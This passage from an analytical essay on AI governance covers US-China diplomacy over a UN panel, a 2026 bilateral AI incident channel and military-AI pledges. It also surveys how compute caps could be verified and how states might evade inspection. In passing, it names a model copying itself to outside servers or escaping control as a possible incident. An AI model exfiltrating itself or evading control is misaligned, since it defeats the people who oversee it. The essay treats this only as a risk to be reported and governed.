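| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warnings, on terms not yet public | Agreed | Agreed |

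American officials voted against the UN's panel and endorsed a multilateral declaration in the same month. None of these texts limited what the United States could build, so legal force can't explain the difference. Subject and setting explain it better, because the New Delhi declaration was about AI adoption, which Kratsios had come to promote, and it created no permanent institution that other governments could steer.

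### China's support for the UN

China presents itself as the defender of UN governance. In Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says China has always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China usually combines this position with calls to respect sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it asks everyone supplying AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", by which it chiefly means American export controls.

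China also invokes sovereignty, but it does so to determine what international bodies may discuss, while the United States does so to reject the bodies themselves. Chinese law requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a global standard on free expression in AI systems would conflict with that requirement. A UN process that begins from respect for each country's laws is unlikely to produce such a standard.

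The rest of China's position also suits its interests. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and China usually speaks there together with the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries. After the vote in February, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building means providing training, equipment and models to countries that have little of their own, and Chinese companies are well placed to supply them.

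China has also been building an institution outside the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In September a journalist questioning Guo described the new organisation as recently founded. China says that such efforts support the UN. They also give China more influence than it has at the UN, because a country that founds and hosts an organisation can shape its membership, staff and agenda from the start.

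Self-interest doesn't discredit the Chinese proposals. Developing countries have their own reasons for wanting a say and technical help, and Kratsios's export programme serves American companies just as openly. It does mean that China's support should count for more as evidence when China has to give something up, and it gives up nothing by supporting a panel that can't ask for secrets.

China has been much less forthcoming when outsiders have asked for information. Early in 2021 a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19 and asked for raw data on 174 early cases, but received summaries instead. That July the WHO proposed a second phase that included laboratory audits, and a senior Chinese health official rejected the plan as arrogance towards science. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group said it was still waiting for genetic sequences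 from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information about laboratory safety. China maintains that it has shared what it had and that the investigation became political.

China's record on weapons is similar. In the test ban negotiations, it tried to make inspections harder to approve. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, after one round of talks the previous November. China has long said that a weaker nuclear power can't safely be as transparent as a stronger one. The Soviet Union had the same argument in 1946, when it was fairly sound, but it is less persuasive when applied to medical records in Wuhan.

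In the August 2025 debate, the Group of 77 and China listed both sovereignty and transparency among their principles for AI governance. These principles would conflict if a future AI body wanted to examine a Chinese laboratory, and judging by the record, sovereignty would probably take precedence.

### The September agreement

The United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that the delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. In Fudan University's (2026) view, the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

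Each side has explained the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The two explanations can't both be entirely right, but each government could use its side's version to tell its own public that it was negotiating from strength.

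Officials then met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters on 20 September and discussed trade as well as AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. When President Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

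The United States and China issued separate texts with nearly the same wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council wrote "AI". According to the White House, however, both leaders had agreed on the American term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

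Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a comparable but more specific agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. "AI incident" is a less clear term than "detonation". It could mean a model that copies itself to outside servers, a cyberattack by a criminal using a Chinese model, or a chatbot's mistake in a military headquarters.

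The last of these had apparently just happened. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN story of 18 September about the American conflict with Iran that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report said it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and had the mission stopped. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Neither government has linked the episode to the agreement, so the connection is inferred from the dates alone.

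The case still helps clarify what the channel is for. Under a broad definition of a reportable threat, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a software error, but it could have kept quiet if the definition covered only models escaping control. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and that China did not want the United States to set the definition alone.

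*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes what Chinese negotiators hoped to settle in November. They wanted a shared scale of risks and rules on which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, with some consequence for a government that failed to report. They also wanted more countries to have a voice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues from the American side that the two governments need to be talking regularly before the first emergency.

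China's past behaviour strengthens the case for that advice. In August 2022 it suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If a government closes a channel to show displeasure, the channel is likely to be closed when both sides most need it. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, though the Chinese statement had few details.

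### What happened in November

Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue by early December. On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But on 24 November, after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri argued that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

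AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November. Bessent described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

These are very different promises. The broader one would cover a ship's automatic missile defences and a drone that finishes an attack after losing its radio link. The narrower one forbids letting a machine launch a major operation on its own, which no general is known to want. It modestly extends the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

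The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. That same week in Geneva, the United States opposed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

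### Why a channel is acceptable and a panel is not

Security concerns alone would favor the UN panel over the alert channel that the United States accepted. A rival that receives an alert learns that a particular model has failed, perhaps how it failed, and therefore where its owner is vulnerable. The panel would see only public information, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies to the channel and not to the panel.

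A hypothetical example shows when a government would send a warning. Suppose an AI system in one country accidentally disrupts networks in the other, and there is a 2% chance that the victim, if told nothing, will mistake the accident for an attack and start a crisis that does 100 units of harm. A warning that the victim is sure to believe prevents two units of harm on average. If the disclosure does 1.5 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed weaknesses, the warning is worth sending. If the victim believes such warnings only half the time, a warning prevents only one unit of harm on average, and silence is the better choice. Regular talks therefore matter even when they decide little, because officials who know each other are more likely to be believed.

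An accidental war between the United States and China would be a disaster for both nuclear powers, and only they can clear up a misunderstanding in time to prevent one. Their direct channel gives them a way to do so, while the UN panel's 40 experts might only be able to explain a year later why an AI system had failed.

The bilateral mechanism also leaves each government in charge. No third country votes on what counts as an incident, and no UN official can publish a finding about either side. The United States lost in the General Assembly by 117 to two, but nothing happens in a bilateral negotiation without its agreement. China has the same protection, which may be why it was content to settle its most sensitive AI business outside the UN, even though it praises the UN as the main channel. The journalist who questioned Guo in September suggested that the new mechanism looked more like the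 American approach than the Chinese one. Guo did not accept that China had changed its position, and said it was willing to use both.

Finally, the channel places no limits on training or deployment, and Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda. Because the channel restricts neither country's ability to compete, Trump could agree to it in the same month that he expressed reluctance about new guardrails.

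If an American or Chinese model escaped control and damaged hospitals in another country, such as Kenya, nothing in the September texts would oblige either government to tell that country. The UN dialogue is one of the few places where Kenya could ask for such a warning, but the government of the country with the most advanced models thinks the dialogue should not exist.

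## Verifying limits on AI without exposing secrets

The alert channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 places no limits on AI, so neither government has to prove anything about its data centres, as both would under a treaty that capped AI development. The strongest security objection to such a treaty is that inspectors looking for violations would also see model weights, training methods and military projects. Vaynman and Volpe expected states to refuse inspection for that reason.

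Engineers have been designing checks meant to reveal violations and little else. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### What a treaty might limit

Several proposals would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would set the cap at 10²⁴ operations until work on superintelligence could go ahead without catastrophic risk. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list three other caps, one of 10²⁵ and two of 10²⁷.

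A lower cap is easier to break in secret because a cheat needs fewer chips. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, the caps translate roughly as follows:

| Cap on one training run | Time 100,000 H100s need to reach it | Time 1,000 H100s need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 10 months |
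| 10²⁷ operations | 10 months | 79 years |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors have to establish that declared work ran as described, that models have any properties the rules require, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. If the only rule is a cap on computing operations, and the cap also covers military training, inspectors don't need to learn what a model is for or how well it performs. Exempting military training would force them to tell military work from civilian work, which is what makes AI so hard to control.

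### The main methods

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They agree that most methods need years of research, but they point out that physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology. However, more access also exposes more secrets.

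| Method | What it can detect | Secret at risk | How to limit the leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Missing or diverted chips | How much computing a country has, and where | Report only rough locations | Near-term |
| Data centre inspections | Undeclared or removed chips | Layout, equipment and security | Managed access | Possible now |
| Power readings | Chips working harder than declared | When and how intensively a site works | Analyse the readings confidentially | Rough checks now, precise ones unproven |
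| Network monitoring | Results of undeclared work leaving the site | Weights and customers' data | Give inspectors only coded fingerprints | Designs and early pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Any violation that staff know about | Anything that staff know | Narrow questions, private reports | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Re-running declared training | False records of a training run | Weights, program and training data | Use isolated computers on the owner's site | Early pilots |
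| Devices in or beside chips | Work that breaks a rule | Everything the chip processes | Encryption, open designs, sealed casings | Years of research |

Counting chips is practical because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones. Only three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips but located the buildings housing only 15% of them.

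A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The check reveals only a rough location, but a government that extracted the key could fake the replies.

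Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. Without touching the software, they would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They could also check the cabling. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Ansari doubts that slow connections will remain an obstacle, because researchers are finding ways to train models with much less communication between chips.

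Power readings reveal little about what computing work is being done, but they are also weak evidence of how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machines' declared capacity. In the worst case β was 1.16, so the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of declared capacity. An operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could hide work equal to at least 41% of that capacity.

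Network monitoring relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and sends only the hashes to inspectors. The inspectors can later select hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the matching data for a confidential check. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. The gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, though it does not detect the work directly.

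Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people the chance falls to 18%, and a government could choose those 20 carefully. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse lie detection technology. They recommend narrow whistleblower programmes that keep reports out of public view, because a whistleblower may reveal unrelated secrets too.

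### One training run from declaration to check

Re-running part of a declared training run gives inspectors much stronger evidence than power readings do. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and a company declares a run of 8 × 10²³ on 1,000 H100s, which should take about 23 days. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, traces a single user's request through a checking system designed for rival states. A system for training would have to monitor a larger group of chips, but the check could follow similar steps:

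1. The company declares which chips it will use and how many operations it expects. It gives the inspectors hashes of its program and training data.
2. During the run, the company saves a copy of the model at the end of each of 1,000 segments and sends the inspectors a hash of each copy.
3. The inspectors choose 60 segments at random. The company could not have known which ones they would pick.
4. The company loads the saved models, program and data for those segments into a small group of isolated computers inside its own data centre.
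5. Computers trusted by each side repeat the segments and compare the results with the company's records.
6. If the computers agree, the inspectors receive the verdict and nothing else.

If a company's computing run were divided into 1,000 equal segments, inspectors could choose 60 at random and re-run them to check the company's records. If the company had spent 50 of the segments on secret work and invented the records for them, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of the 50. Re-running the 60 segments would take 6% of the computing that the original run used.

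The company would worry most about the isolated computers, because some would belong to a rival and would process the company's actual weights. Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of machines from different suppliers and letting each side see exactly what leaves the room. Even a false error report could leak a little information, so the two sides would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

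Accurate records may also fail an exact comparison with a repeated calculation, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how customers can check an AI provider's work despite these differences. The customer uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records, then repeats the calculation in protected hardware and accepts small rounding differences. But a rival state might not trust that hardware.

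A mismatch may mean cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate one, and cites Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. But if the company can't produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the check outright.

The inspectors must also account for the rest of the chips' time. Over a 30-day month the company has 30,000 chip-days, and the declared run used about 23,000. Reaching the cap takes about 29,000, so the other 7,000 are too few, but five months of similar gaps would be enough. The company might also claim that its program ran more slowly than it did and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how fast a program should run among the problems researchers still have to solve.

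Power readings become more useful here. Kimpson and colleagues found that β fell to 0.059 if inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator was under the tightest restrictions. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a similar fraction would be 590 chips, which could reach a cap of 10²⁴ in about seven weeks but would need more than a century to reach 10²⁷.

### What engineers have tested

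*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects under way in the summer of 2026. Amodo was building a pilot system to re-run work and monitor network traffic on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing was operating a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. The promise to publish failures matters because both firms want to develop this technology. Both projects are much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

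Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs. Ansari reports 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who is trying to fool it. Trial factory visits for biological weapons inspection had the same limitation, because the hosts had nothing to hide.

Much of the rest has been proposed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months. The isolated computers use familiar parts, but their security as a whole is unproven.

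### Chips that another country can switch off

The most ambitious proposal is to attach a monitor to every AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof casing that would hold each chip and a second processor, which would monitor all data going in and out. This processor could confirm that a model used fewer operations than the cap without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open the casing, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

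Chips already have some of the necessary features. The H100 can protect one cloud customer's work from other customers, but those protections were not designed to stop an attacker with physical access to the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that monitors built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use.

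The same processor could enforce rules as well as check them. Petrie and colleagues suggest it might block the chip unless the owner regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months. Whoever controlled the updates could then shut down another country's data centres. This sovereignty objection would apply even if the device never leaked a secret. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would hold that power.

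Countries have reason to fear that imported chips could be disabled from abroad. In June 2026 an American order cut foreign customers off from two models. Disabling their chips would go further, because a disabled chip can't run any model, including one its owner built. China had already raised this concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold there contained back doors. Nvidia denied that they did.

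One answer is to build devices that report violations but don't stop them. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional and would let the chip's owner set the rules. Other governments would have to respond to a reported violation with diplomacy or sanctions, as they do under most arms control treaties. They could not immediately stop a dangerous training run, but this approach would remove the strongest sovereignty objection.

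Another answer is shared control, so that several governments must approve a shutdown. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and its effect would depend heavily on what the governments vote on. Suppose five states share control and decisions need three votes. If chips stop unless three states renew their licences, any three can shut down another member's data centres by doing nothing. If chips keep running unless three states vote to disable them, a violator with two allies can block a shutdown.

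Governments could also design the hardware together. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting all parties monitor the factories. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The paper acknowledges that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research and testing.

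Cankaya thinks jointly trusted chips are the wrong goal. A saboteur can alter a chip's chemistry during manufacture in a way that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Three decades of work on nuclear verification produced only the simplest kind of jointly trusted electronics. In Cankaya's system, each side relies on its own computers, and both inspect only simple optical parts. For example, a glass splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that the signals contain only hashes.

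This is the most convincing answer for rivals because neither side has to trust the other's electronics. But it covers only the checking equipment, so a country that suspects a hidden switch inside the AI chips themselves would still have to make its own chips or accept the risk.

### The sceptics' case

Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting secret sites the part of verification most likely to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

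These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and that roughly a million chips may have no traceable owner. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more than researchers using public sources can.

Algorithms also keep improving. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. Ansari adds that developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem. Both can improve abilities in ways that a cap on training would not cover. Anyone evading the cap could also spread a training run over many small sites. Startups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, across several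 continents using ordinary internet connections.

Some politicians are also reluctant to pause AI development when a rival might continue. Cankaya and colleagues quote the American vice president, JD Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

Sceptics' claim that verification would expose a country's most valuable AI secrets is weak against a treaty with a high compute cap, but much stronger against one with a low cap. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Governments could therefore check a high cap mainly by counting chips, visiting large sites and using their own intelligence, none of which requires access to model weights. Checking a low cap requires close monitoring of many small sites with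 equipment that is not ready.

However, a high cap permits more dangerous training, and it would become less useful each year as algorithms improve. Governments that started with a high cap would have to lower it later, and would then face the harder inspection problem.

### Clauses for leaving or relaxing the limits

Governments may be more willing to accept a cap if they know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, distinguishes conditions for raising a cap from conditions for ending the agreement. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have signed, while some countries with less advanced AI have not, and recommends these terms:

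- The agreement lasts five years.
- During that time a new organisation proposes the conditions for raising the cap. They must deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
- If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A party may withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

The notice period for withdrawal is based on how fast a rival could catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so parties that saw an outsider start building would have time to leave and stay ahead. The test ban treaty requires six months' notice.

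Finke rates each type of clause on criteria that include accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether AI has become safer, and how much sovereignty it preserves. A right to withdraw for extraordinary events scores high on sovereignty and low on accuracy, because a government can leave even if the danger hasn't decreased. Tying the cap to progress in safety research is more accurate, but governments might object to letting a council of experts decide when there has been enough progress.

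A government that is unsure how AI will develop takes a smaller risk by joining for five years than by joining permanently, so an easy exit should attract more members. But an easy exit also makes each member's promise less valuable to the others. A government could spend the four months preparing its program and data, then use 100,000 H100s to pass a cap of 10²⁴ operations within seven hours of leaving. Its rivals would expect this and make similar preparations, and the race would resume. Companies could also prepare before the five years ran out if they expected the agreement to lapse.

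Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That would make the agreement firmer, but it would remove reassurance that a cautious government might need before signing, and a government determined to leave could still break the agreement. Continuing inspections until the last day of the notice period would be a better safeguard. The other parties would then know whether the departing state had started early, and would have up to four months to persuade it to stay.
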